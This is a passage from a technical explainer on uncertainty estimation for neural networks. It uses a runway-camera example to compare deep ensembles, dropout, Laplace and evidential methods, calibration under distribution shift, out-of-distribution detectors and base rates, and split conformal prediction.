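The factor p(y | x, w) is the softmax output of the network with weights w. The factor p(w | D), called the posterior, comes from Bayes' theorem:

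$$p(w \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid w)\,p(w)}{p(D)}$$

Here p(w) is the prior, which is how plausible the weights are before we see the data. p(D | w) is the product of the softmax values that these weights give to the correct labels of the training images.

Nobody can compute this exactly for a network of useful size. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, point to two obstacles, the posterior itself and the integral over it. The denominator p(D) alone requires a sum over all settings of the weights. If a network had 25 million weights and each could take only two values, the number of settings would have more than 7.5 million digits. Practical methods therefore take a small number M of settings and average their outputs:

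$$p(y \mid x, D) \approx \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p(y \mid x, w_m)$$

They differ mainly in where the settings come from.

### Deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout

The vendor's five networks use the deep ensemble method, which Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell introduced in 2017. The vendor trains each network separately from different random initial weights, runs all of them on each new image and averages the softmax outputs. The ensemble needs five training runs, five sets of weights in memory and five passes per image, although several processors can run the passes in parallel.

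Networks trained from different seeds are not strictly draws from the posterior. Their advantage is that separate runs can end at very different weights that fit the data equally well, whereas most methods that need less compute explore only the neighbourhood of one trained network. *VOLTA* (2026) summarises early results in which ensembles were calibrated at least as well as approximate Bayesian networks.

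Monte Carlo dropout, which Gal and Ghahramani proposed in 2016, gets varied predictions from a single network. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random selection of the values inside the network at each step, so that the network does not depend too heavily on any of them. Developers normally disable it after training. Gal and Ghahramani left it on, ran the same image through the network many times with different values switched off, and averaged the outputs. If the network already has dropout layers, the method needs no extra training or memory, but 20 passes take 20 times as long as one unless they run in parallel.

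The engineer chooses the dropout rate, which controls how much the passes differ. *Probabilistic Machine Learning for Uncertainty-Aware Diagnosis of Industrial Systems* (2025) objects that a credible approximation to the posterior should depend on the training data, but the dropout rate usually does not. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) adds that the networks produced by dropout resemble each other and that the method underestimates uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs.

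### The Laplace approximation

The Laplace approximation also starts from one trained network, but uses the training data to determine how far the weights may vary:

1. Train the network as usual and keep the final weights, w*.
2. Measure how sharply the training loss (including a penalty that represents the prior) rises as the weights move away from w*. These measurements form a matrix of second derivatives, H.
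3. Treat the posterior as a normal distribution with mean w* and covariance H⁻¹.
4. Draw several sets of weights from this distribution and average their softmax outputs.

With a single weight, H is one number h and the variance is 1/h. If the loss rises steeply on both sides of w*, only values near w* fit the data well, so the draws stay close to it. If the loss is almost flat, many values fit the data about equally well and the draws spread out.

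H has a row and a column for every weight, so 25 million weights would require more than 600 trillion entries. Engineers therefore often apply the method only to the last layer. If the runway network's last layer turns 2,048 values into two logits, it has 4,098 weights and H has about 17 million entries, which is easy to store. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the same layer would have about two million weights and H about four trillion entries. *Evidential Transformation Network* (2026) used the method as a baseline on ImageNet and kept only the diagonal of H because computing resources were limited.

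Applying the method only to the last layer leaves out uncertainty in the earlier layers. If those layers produce the same 2,048 values for an image of a snow-covered tug as for an image of an empty runway, each draw of the last layer's weights will give both images the same probabilities.

### Evidential networks

In 2018, Sensoy and colleagues proposed avoiding sampling by training one network to output its own uncertainty. For K labels, an evidential network returns K positive numbers, α₁ to α_K, instead of K probabilities. These numbers are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over lists of probabilities that sum to 1. The probability the network gives to label k is its mean under this distribution, α_k divided by the sum of all the α values, and that sum measures how concentrated the distribution is.

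For example, (9, 1) and (90, 10) both give "clear" a probability of 0.9, but the standard deviation of that probability is about 0.09 with (9, 1) and about 0.03 with (90, 10). The values (1, 1) make every probability from 0 to 1 equally likely, which represents complete ignorance.

Shen and colleagues restate the training loss of the original method as

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi \sim \mathrm{Dir}(\alpha)}\bigl[\lVert \pi - y\rVert^2\bigr] + \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha)\,\|\,\mathrm{Dir}(1,\dots,1)\bigr)$$

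where π is a list of probabilities drawn from the network's distribution and y has a 1 for the right label and 0 for the others. The squared distance is a Brier score averaged over the draws. The other term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another, and it penalises the network for moving away from complete ignorance. The developer chooses λ, which sets the strength of that penalty.

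| Method | Training | Memory | Work per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble of M networks | M runs | M sets of weights | M passes |
| Monte Carlo dropout | One run | One set of weights | One pass per sample, often 10 to 20 |
| Laplace, last layer only | One run, then the matrix H | One set of weights and H | One pass, then cheap samples of the last layer |
| Evidential network | One run with a special loss | One set of weights | One pass |

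### Large pretrained models

An ensemble of five networks is practical for a runway camera, but training even a second copy of a language model with tens of billions of weights from scratch usually is not. Researchers instead apply the same methods to a small set of added weights. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the pretrained weights and trains a pair of small matrices alongside each of some of the large ones, and recent comparisons estimate uncertainty only in these added matrices.

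*Robust Langevin Sampling under State-Dependent Heavy-Tailed Noise with Applications to LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses reference implementations of nine such methods. Its ensemble has ten separately trained adapters, its dropout baseline averages ten passes at a dropout rate of 0.1, and its Laplace baseline fits a normal distribution around one fine-tuned adapter. *Evidential Transformation Network* uses 20 dropout passes and ensembles of three models that differ in the order of their training data. The two papers' results for "deep ensembles" therefore describe different methods.

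*Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) reports that ensembles needed about three times the memory and training time of ordinary fine-tuning, while its own method needed 1.003 times the memory and 1.229 times the training time. It also reports that dropout needed four times the training time, which is surprising because dropout's main attraction is that it takes little computation to train. These figures come from the developers of a competing method, so an independent measurement would be useful.

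An ensemble of ten adapters needs fewer resources than an ensemble of ten full models, but it also captures less of the uncertainty. All ten adapters use the same frozen weights, so if the pretrained model has learned something false, they will probably all repeat it.

### Splitting uncertainty into two parts

Averaging gives a better probability but hides whether the networks disagreed. An average of 0.5 can mean that every network returned 0.5, as might happen with the four dark pixels at dusk, or that half of them gave "clear" a probability near 1 and the other half gave "occupied" a probability near 1, as might happen with snow.

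The usual way to separate these cases is based on entropy, which measures how spread out a list of probabilities is:

$$H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

With two labels, entropy runs from 0 bits, when one label has probability 1, to 1 bit, when both have 0.5. Let p_m be the probabilities from network m and p̄ their average over M networks. The entropy of the average is the total uncertainty. Because p̄ is an average, the total can be written as

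$$H(\bar p) = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \sum_k p_{m,k}\log_2 \bar p_k$$

Subtracting the average entropy of the individual networks leaves

$$H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_m H(p_m) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \sum_k p_{m,k}\log_2\frac{p_{m,k}}{\bar p_k}$$

The right-hand side is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between each network and the average. It is never negative, and it is zero only if all the networks return the same probabilities. It also equals the mutual information between the label and the choice of network, meaning how much the label would reveal about which network was right. Rearranged, the equation gives

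$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m H(p_m)}_{\text{called aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\text{disagreement}}_{\text{called epistemic}}$$

| Two networks' probabilities for "clear" and "occupied" | Total | Average entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9/0.1 and 0.1/0.9 | 1 bit | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 0.5/0.5 and 0.5/0.5 | 1 bit | 1 | 0 |
| 0.99/0.01 and 0.99/0.01 | 0.08 bits | 0.08 | 0 |

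The top two rows have the same average, and the split distinguishes them as intended. In the last row, both networks assign a probability close to 1 to a clear runway. If the image actually shows a snow-covered tug, and both networks were trained on the same summer images, both are wrong for the same reason and their disagreement is still 0. The split is mathematically exact, but calling disagreement "epistemic uncertainty" assumes that networks disagree where their training data is inadequate.

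### Testing the split

If the two parts measured different things, some images would score high on one and low on the other. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) tested this with ResNet-50 image classifiers on ImageNet. The paper reimplemented nineteen ways of estimating uncertainty, twelve of which produce a range of predictions that the formula can split. For all twelve, images with a high aleatoric part also tended to have a high epistemic part, with rank correlations between 0.78 and 0.99. On CIFAR-10, eleven of the twelve had correlations of at least 0.93.

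Some correlation between the two parts is unavoidable. Ambiguous images are rare in ImageNet, so networks have also had less opportunity to learn about them. Mucsányi and his coauthors estimated this effect with a related formula and found that it explained a correlation of at most 0.45. The parts are probably also correlated because neither can exceed the total. If the average prediction is 0.99/0.01, both parts are at most 0.08 bits, so the many easy images in ImageNet have low values for both.

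They also compared the estimates with the entropy of the labels that several people had given each image, which served as the true aleatoric uncertainty. Almost every method had a rank correlation between 0.37 and 0.46 with this entropy. Even a perfect method would not reach 1, because many images have tied values, but the highest possible correlation is unknown.

One pair of estimates had a correlation of only 0.15. The first was the entropy of an ordinary network's softmax output. The second came from the Mahalanobis method, which measures how far an image lies from the training images in the network's internal representation. However, the method's developers tune it on examples of unfamiliar images, and this benchmark used the same kind of unfamiliar images for tuning and testing.

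The networks in this study had finished training on more than a million images, so they may have had little epistemic uncertainty left to detect. Mucsányi and colleagues tried adding some artificially, and the correlations did not fall much.

### Disputes about the two kinds of uncertainty

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) argues that formulas fail to separate the two kinds of uncertainty because the kinds lack clear definitions, rather than because the formulas are poor. Researchers have used "epistemic" for three different quantities: the spread of the weights, the disagreement term, and the uncertainty that would disappear with unlimited new data. At best, one of these estimates another.

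One study tested how well disagreement predicts the uncertainty that more data would remove, using models simple enough for the Bayesian average to be computed exactly. With few observations, the estimate could still be far off, because it depends on the model's prediction of what the new data will look like. That prediction is hardest when the model has been trained on little data, which is also when the estimate would be most useful.

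Disagreement is useful in active learning, where an engineer chooses which images to label next. Choosing images by disagreement worked better than choosing them by total entropy. Bickford Smith and colleagues suggest this is because disagreement tracks how much the next few labels will change the weights, even though it tracks the long-run reduction in uncertainty poorly.

They propose starting from the decision instead, and define the uncertainty about an image as the expected loss from the best available action. Suppose that clearing a landing on an occupied runway has a loss of 100 and sending an aircraft around needlessly has a loss of 1. If the probability of "occupied" is p, the expected loss is 100p for clearing the landing and 1 − p for sending the aircraft around. The uncertainty is the smaller of the two, which is largest when p is about 0.01. Entropy is largest when p is 0.5,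 even though the controller should clearly send the aircraft around at that point.

In *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) also argue that popular definitions of the two kinds of uncertainty contradict each other, and prefer a range of uncertainties tied to practical tasks. *JUCAL* (2026) keeps the distinction but points out that measuring something additional can reduce aleatoric uncertainty, for example by using a better camera at dusk.

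Conversely, more data do not always remove a lack of knowledge. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that no classification can define epistemic uncertainty both as the disagreement term and as the part that vanishes with more training data. The proof uses a case in which the label depends on an unknown fact, and data from normal use contain no information about that fact. For example, an airport rule might determine whether a runway with a snowplough on its shoulder counts as "occupied". If the camera has never recorded a snowplough there, a million more images from normal use would leave the full 1 bit of uncertainty in place, but asking the airport about the rule would remove it.

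Despite this result, epistemic uncertainty can still be defined as a lack of knowledge that additional data could reduce, provided the data are suitable. A vendor who reports high epistemic uncertainty still has to find out which data would reduce it, since more of the same may not help.

### Objections to evidential networks

The critics of evidential networks argue that the training loss does not teach a network to represent its own ignorance. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, first consider the loss without its penalty term. With two labels, let π be the probability of "occupied" drawn from the network's distribution, π̄ its mean, and y the right answer, 0 or 1. Then

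$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\pi - y)^2\bigr] = (\bar\pi - y)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\pi)$$

Any spread in π adds to the loss, so training favours complete certainty about the probability, whether the network was trained on ten images or a million.

The penalty term prevents this, but λ then largely determines the network's uncertainty estimate. Bengs and his coauthors simulated tosses of a fair coin and computed the distribution that minimised the loss. On their scale, 0 meant complete certainty about the coin's bias and 9.97 meant complete ignorance. With λ at 0.00001, the uncertainty was 0 after 10 tosses. With λ at 10, it was 9.96 after 10 tosses and still 4.87 after 100,000, which is enough tosses to determine the bias very precisely.

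Shen and colleagues derived the exact target for a large group of evidential methods. Given unlimited data and a perfectly flexible network, training drives each output towards

$$\alpha_k = 1 + \frac{1}{\lambda}\, p(k \mid x)$$

where p(k | x) is the true probability of label k for this image. If the true probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1 and λ is 0.01, the target is (91, 11), and the number of training images appears nowhere in it. For the squared loss of the original method, the target has no simple formula but is fixed in the same way. In their experiments, accuracy rose as the training set grew while the reported epistemic uncertainty stayed almost constant. The reported aleatoric uncertainty changed with λ, although a training setting cannot change how ambiguous an image is.

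Shen and colleagues reach much the same conclusion as Bengs and colleagues, but in a different way. They consider the proofs by Bengs and colleagues faulty because those proofs treat the entropy of a single point as 0 rather than minus infinity. Juergens and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, conclude that these methods measure epistemic uncertainty only in relative terms, so a value may rank one image above another without being meaningful on its own.

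The case for evidential networks is that they need little computation and perform well. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* found them considerably better than other methods at telling right answers from wrong ones on ImageNet, but they were also less accurate classifiers, and the advantage disappeared at similar accuracy. Shen and colleagues accept that evidential networks can detect unfamiliar images well. *Deep Evidential Regression* (2019), which extends the approach to continuous quantities such as depth, denies that it "conflates aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty" and offers an experiment as evidence, but it predates the argument about λ. Proponents have since published more general versions in *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025) and *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning* (2026), both of which cite the critics. A new version can escape the objection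 only if its training target changes with the amount of data.

Shen and colleagues suggest such a target. They train several networks on different random subsets of the data, then train one evidential network to reproduce the spread of those networks' predictions. The evidential network was among the best in their comparison and needs only one pass per image, but the developer has to train the whole ensemble first.

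### Judging a method without a true value

Testers can check a network's accuracy and calibration by comparing its predictions with the labels in a test set. They cannot check its epistemic uncertainty this way because, as Bengs and colleagues point out, no data set could contain the true value, which is a property of the learner and its assumptions rather than of the images. Repeated human labels provide a rough substitute for the true aleatoric uncertainty. For epistemic uncertainty, researchers use proxy tasks in which a good estimate should help.

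| Proxy task | What scores well | Why this is not the same as measuring epistemic uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting wrong answers | Higher uncertainty on wrong answers than on right ones | The cause of the error makes no difference |
| Abstaining | High accuracy on the answers that remain | A more accurate network scores higher even if its uncertainty estimates are no better |
| Calibration | Confidence that matches the share of right answers | A constant confidence can score perfectly |
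| Detecting unfamiliar images | Higher uncertainty on images from another source | The network may know the answer to an unfamiliar image |
| Choosing images to label | Fast improvement after each new label | Short-term gains count, even if much ignorance remains |

*Legitimate ground-truth-free metrics for deep uncertainty classification scoring* (2024) proves that metrics computed from ordinary test labels are tied to an interpretable true value related to whether a prediction deserves trust. This supports using them to decide when to rely on an answer, which is mostly what the controller needs. The proof does not help the authority find out whether the vendor should collect winter images or buy a better camera.

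On some of these tasks the elaborate methods have little to offer over plain softmax confidence. In the ImageNet benchmark, most came within 0.014 of an ordinary network at detecting wrong answers, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and only a few beat it at abstaining. The Laplace approximation greatly improved the ECE, but so did temperature scaling, which is much simpler. Both had the benefit of extra labelled images. (Images from changed conditions are a harder test, and one that matters more for snow.)

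The best method also depends on the proxy and the data set. On nine of the thirteen tasks, the ranking of methods on CIFAR-10 correlated at 0.5 or less with the ranking on ImageNet. The authority should therefore specify the task and data set before the vendor runs the comparison, or the vendor can report whichever proxy favours its method.

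## Uncertainty estimates on shifted and unfamiliar inputs

If the authority has 10,000 labelled summer images, it can count the network's mistakes in summer without using the confidence values. It has no such count for snow, so on the first snowy morning only the network's output could warn the controllers. They therefore need the uncertainty estimate most on the inputs for which the test provides the least evidence.

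*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of shift. Under covariate shift, such as snow on the runway, one of the two labels is still right, and a tester who later collects and labels such images can check calibration on them. Under semantic shift, such as an image taken with the lens cap on, neither label is right, so the system's confidence cannot match how often it is right, and the tester can only check whether it flags the image.

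### Why confidence can approach 1 far from the training data

One might expect a network's confidence to fall as its inputs become stranger. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that in a common kind of network it eventually rises. These networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on a positive number unchanged and replace a negative one with 0. The argument goes as follows:

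1. As long as no unit switches between its two states, the whole network is a linear function of the input plus a constant. Each combination of states applies in one region of the space of inputs, and the number of regions is finite.
2. Multiply an input x by a growing number α, so that the points αx form a straight ray. The regions are convex, which means the ray cannot return to one it has left. Beyond some value of α it therefore stays in a single region.
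3. In that region the logit for label k is αs_k + b_k, where s_k and b_k no longer change.
4. The gap between the highest logit and any other grows in proportion to α, so the confidence tends to 1:

$$p_k(\alpha x) = \frac{1}{1+\sum_{l \neq k} e^{-\alpha(s_k-s_l)-(b_k-b_l)}} \;\to\; 1$$

For two labels whose s values differ by 0.5 and whose constants are equal, the confidence is 0.73 at α = 2, 0.993 at α = 10 and 0.99995 at α = 20. Temperature scaling only delays this rise, since at a temperature of 2, α has to be twice as large to produce the same confidence.

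The proof covers fully connected, convolutional and residual layers with ReLUs, and the usual kinds of pooling, but not transformers, whose attention layers are not piecewise linear. It also requires that the linear function in the last region does not treat two labels identically, which Hein and colleagues consider a very weak condition, and it leaves out a negligible set of directions. The most important condition for a camera is that inputs can grow without limit. Pixel values have a maximum, so the theorem does not apply directly to images.

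Hein and colleagues multiplied random noise images by increasing factors until the network's confidence reached 99.9%. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10. When they forced the scaled images back into the valid pixel range, confidence was still above 95% for 98.7% of the images with the digit network and 99.9% with the CIFAR-10 network.

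Training can reduce a network's overconfidence on unfamiliar inputs. Hein and colleagues trained a second CIFAR-10 network to return low confidence on noise. Its mean confidence on noise was 0.100, the lowest possible value with ten labels, compared with 0.825 for the first network. On photographs of house numbers, mean confidence fell from 0.800 to 0.263. On CIFAR-100, whose pictures resemble the training images but show other classes, it stayed at 0.764. A snowy runway is probably more like the CIFAR-100 case, since most of the picture looks the same as it would without snow.

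People can also deliberately alter a network's confidence values by tampering with its inputs, so a good calibration result counts as evidence only where nobody has both the means and a motive to do so.

### Calibration as conditions get worse

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) ran the first large comparison of uncertainty methods under shift in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* They trained networks on clean images and tested them on images with 16 kinds of corruption, such as blur, at five levels of intensity. This gave 80 corrupted versions of the CIFAR-10 test set and 80 of ImageNet's. For each method, the table shows the median and upper quartile of the ECE over these versions.

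| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Every method got worse as the corruption increased. Temperature scaling was still better than no correction, but a temperature fitted to clean images cannot adjust to corruption added later. Ensembles degraded least, and five networks gave most of the benefit of larger ensembles. Doubling a network's filters did not help under medium or strong corruption, so an ensemble's larger size does not explain its advantage.

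The results were less consistent on other data. On handwritten digits, a Bayesian method that did not scale to ImageNet was the most robust. On a data set of advertising clicks, temperature scaling raised the median ECE from 0.097 to 0.113. In a test on DNA, networks trained on ten classes of bacteria received sequences from those classes mixed with sequences from 60 others. Even for the best method, fewer than 65% of the answers with a confidence of 0.9 or more were right.

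*Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) closely replicated the CIFAR-10 findings for single networks, dropout and ensembles, using the same protocol with a different residual network. However, later work has qualified two of the broader conclusions.

Ovadia and colleagues concluded that better calibration on the ordinary test set does not usually carry over to shifted data. Minderer and colleagues compared architectures and found that the models with the best calibration on ordinary ImageNet images were also the best calibrated on several shifted versions. The results are compatible because Ovadia and colleagues mostly compared methods applied to the same architecture. Minderer and colleagues also found that larger models were better calibrated under shift, and that the calibration of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer models worsened more slowly than that of older families.

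The newer, underconfident networks that Hekler and colleagues tested are an exception to the other conclusion, that calibration always gets worse with shift. On ImageNet-V2, a freshly collected test set, their ECE fell by between 0.022 and 0.037, while that of the older networks rose by between 0.016 and 0.051. Shift raises confidence relative to accuracy, which cancelled part of the newer networks' initial error. I'd call this luck rather than robustness. Temperature scaling removes the initial underconfidence, which had acted as a safety margin. For a network called EVA, ECE was higher with temperature scaling than without it, by 0.018 at the fourth level of corruption and by 0.034 at the fifth. A vendor who recalibrates such a network on summer images may therefore make it less safe in snow.

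Blurred benchmark photographs only roughly approximate real changes. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models on eight tasks with shifts that occur in practice, such as a different X-ray scanner or a different stain on tissue samples. Ensembles of three networks again improved calibration under shift, as did starting from a large pretrained model. For single networks, the most effective step was adding unrelated pictures of textures to the images used for recalibration, about one for every ten ordinary images. This often worsened calibration on unshifted images, and in ensembles it often worsened calibration under shift too, perhaps because averaging the networks' predictions had already lowered their confidence.

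Recent results from other fields are mixed:

- In satellite images, *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found an ECE of 0.400 under heavy cloud before temperature scaling and 0.403 after it. Ensembles helped only partly. A last layer based on a Gaussian process, a method whose uncertainty typically grows with distance from the training data, roughly halved the overconfidence at high cloud levels. Ovadia and colleagues had tried a similar layer on CIFAR-10 without success.
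- In object detection for driving, *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) found that ordinary recalibration was hardly better than none on corrupted data. Its own method, which adjusts confidence according to how densely the training data cover similar inputs, did better. In the tests by Roschewitz and colleagues, a related method helped on some tasks and did harm on others.
- For networks that process graphs, *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) found that ensembles gained little over a single network, with or without shift.

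According to *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation* (2026), when the training set is small, scores vary so much by chance that comparisons between two methods become unreliable. A vendor with a few thousand runway images could easily have this problem.

Ideally, the vendor could predict the error rate in new conditions from unlabelled images. *ODP-Bench* (2025) tested ten algorithms for this on 1,444 trained models and 29 shifted test sets. The algorithms worked on some shifts, such as synthetic corruptions, but none was dependable across the real-world ones. To estimate the error rate in snow reliably, someone still has to collect and label images taken in snow.

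### Detectors of unfamiliar inputs

An engineer can add a detector instead of correcting the confidence. The detector computes a score for each image and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The usual measure of its quality is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen unfamiliar image as more unfamiliar than a randomly chosen familiar one.

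The simplest detector, which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed as a baseline, flags an input when the softmax confidence is low. Li and colleagues note that it remains competitive with far more elaborate methods, but they object that it measures doubt about which label is right rather than whether the input is unfamiliar. It would flag the four dark pixels at dusk, even though they are a familiar sight, but would not flag an unfamiliar object that happens to resemble one of the labelled classes.

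Other detectors use distance in feature space. The features are the values that the network passes to its last layer, such as the 2,048 values in the runway network. The Mahalanobis method computes the average features μ_c of the training images for each label c, together with a covariance matrix Σ that describes how the features vary around those averages. For a new image with features h, the score is the distance to the nearest average:

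$$d(h) = \min_c\,(h-\mu_c)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu_c)$$

This method fails when the network has not learned the features that distinguish unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and used the method to detect dogs. The AUROC was 0.537, barely better than chance, because a network can tell cats from vehicles without learning what distinguishes cats from dogs. On ImageNet, restricting the distance to the most useful features raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. However, choosing those features required examples of the unfamiliar images, and the features that worked best for one kind of unfamiliar image made detection of other kinds worse.

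A density model learns from the training images how probable each possible image is. Flagging improbable images seems a more direct way to detect unfamiliar inputs, but these models can assign a higher likelihood to unfamiliar inputs than to familiar ones. According to Li and colleagues, *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), by Nalisnick and colleagues, was among the papers that reported this.

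This can happen because the most probable single outcome need not be a typical one. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, the most probable sequence of 10,000 tosses is all heads. But a typical sequence has about 1,000 tails, so anyone who saw all heads would suspect a different coin. Similarly, a blank grey image might get a higher density than any real photograph of the runway.

Li and colleagues conclude that detectors built on ordinary classifiers are misspecified, with "no easy fix". That seems right if the aim is to detect every change in the source of the images. But if the network handles light snow well, alarms for light snow are a nuisance. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a benchmark that compares nearly 40 methods on ImageNet, therefore includes a setting where the detector should accept shifted images of known classes and flag only unknown classes.

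### Can a detector learn what unfamiliar inputs look like?

The vendor can train a detector on familiar images, but the unfamiliar ones could be anything. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), Fang and colleagues study when an algorithm trained only on familiar data can get as close as desired to the lowest achievable error, given enough data. In one setting, they prove that this is possible only if the algorithm can choose from every possible function, except perhaps the one that calls everything unfamiliar. Familiar images alone do not determine where the boundary should lie, so if one of these functions is missing, there is a case in which it would have been the right answer. A network of fixed size cannot represent all of these functions when the inputs are images.

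Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, call the existing theory "highly pessimistic", given that detectors work reasonably well in practice. The negative results apply when a single amount of data must suffice in every case. Several of them become positive if the amount may differ from case to case. This improves the theory but is of limited help to the authority, because a vendor who does not know which case applies cannot tell whether its data were sufficient.

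In practice, testers choose some unfamiliar images and measure how many the detector catches. A detection rate of 95% applies to those images, and the rate may be much lower for an object that nobody thought to include.

### False alarms and base rates

An AUROC does not show how a detector performs at the threshold the engineer sets, so researchers also report the false-positive rate at a true-positive rate of 95%, or FPR95. As *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (2023) points out, researchers disagree about which images are the positives, so a buyer has to ask which definition a vendor uses. If the unfamiliar images are the positives, FPR95 is the share of familiar images that raise a false alarm when the detector catches 95% of the unfamiliar ones. If the familiar images are the positives, it is the share of unfamiliar images that the detector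 misses when it accepts 95% of the familiar ones.

Suppose a detector catches 95% of unfamiliar images and raises false alarms on 5% of familiar ones, and 1 image in 1,000 is unfamiliar. For 100,000 images, the expected numbers are:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Familiar | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
| Total | 5,090 | 94,910 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms (about 1.9%) are real. If the camera takes one image a minute, controllers would get about 73 alarms a day, only one or two of them real, and would probably soon stop checking them. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.1%. The absence of an alarm is more informative, since only about 1 in 19,000 unflagged images is unfamiliar.

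Published detectors can do much worse than 5%. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports that OpenMax, an older method, averages an AUROC of 0.89 and an FPR95 of 34% on six sets of unfamiliar images, for networks trained on CIFAR-10. If that 34% is the false-alarm rate, only about 1 in 360 alarms in the runway example would be real.

The AUROC does not reflect this problem because it does not depend on how common unfamiliar images are. *An Effective Baseline for Robustness to Distributional Shift* (2021) describes this as a desirable property, which it is when comparing detectors across test sets. Hendrycks and Gimpel had already warned that the AUROC is not ideal when one class is much rarer than the other. They also reported the area under the precision-recall curve, which does depend on how common each class is. Precision is the share of alarms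 that are real. But benchmarks often contain a far higher share of unfamiliar images than an airport would see, so the precision measured on them is a poor guide to precision in daily use.

*OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a set of medical benchmarks, notes that unfamiliar inputs are rare in clinics and suggests that developers might therefore prefer highly sensitive detectors. That makes sense when a miss could be disastrous, but higher sensitivity also produces more false alarms. Detection speed matters too. In *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), which tests detectors on a simulated lunar lander, the strongest detector for changes in the craft's dynamics was slow to react.

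The figure of 1.9% also applies to a single alarm considered alone. At one image a minute, 1 in 1,000 images amounts to about nine hours a year, which could be a single snowy day. On that day about 95% of the images would raise an alarm, compared with 5% on other days, and the controllers would notice. A long run of alarms is good evidence of snow only if the false alarms are scattered. It no longer is if the detector also raises an alarm on every image for half an hour at sunset.

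## Prediction sets and abstention with a stated error rate

A network's confidence scores may rank images from easy to hard even if they are badly calibrated. A vendor can then choose a confidence threshold using labelled images held out from training. If a threshold leads to errors on 10% of those images, it should lead to errors on about 10% of new images from the same source, whether or not the scores are calibrated.

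Engineers use such thresholds in two ways. The network can return a prediction set, a list of labels long enough to contain the correct label at a chosen rate. Or it can abstain on images with a poor score, to keep the error rate among its remaining answers at or below a chosen level.

### Split conformal prediction

The best-known way to build prediction sets is conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and others developed in the late 1990s. The split version, which needs only one trained network, followed in 2002. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, give the procedure as follows:

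1. Choose a score s(x, y) that is high when label y fits image x badly. A simple choice is 1 minus the softmax value of y.
2. Compute the score of the right label for each of n held-out images.
3. Choose an error rate α. Sort the n scores and take the k-th smallest as the threshold q, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up.
4. For a new image, return every label whose score is at most q.

With 999 held-out images and an error rate of 10%, k is 1,000 × 0.9 = 900, so the threshold is the 900th smallest score. Suppose this score is 0.7 for a network that classifies runways as "clear" or "occupied". The prediction set then contains every label with a softmax value of at least 0.3. An image with 0.95 for "clear" and 0.05 for "occupied" gets only "clear". An image with 0.6 and 0.4 gets both labels, so the controller should check the runway visually.

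A better network can return sets with no labels. Network B, from the earlier comparison of two vendors, gave the right label a softmax value of at least 0.99 on about 95% of its test images. At an error rate of 10%, its threshold would be so strict that the 500 images with a confidence below 0.9 would get no label. The procedure sets the threshold so that about 90% of the sets contain the right label, and a network that is right 98% of the time can only fall to that rate by returning empty sets. Sets with two labels would appear only if the authority asked for an error rate below 2%.

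### Why the guarantee holds

The proof requires the held-out images and the new image to be exchangeable, which means that every order in which they might have arrived is equally likely. Independent draws from one unchanging source are exchangeable. For 999 held-out images, and assuming no two scores are equal, the argument is short:

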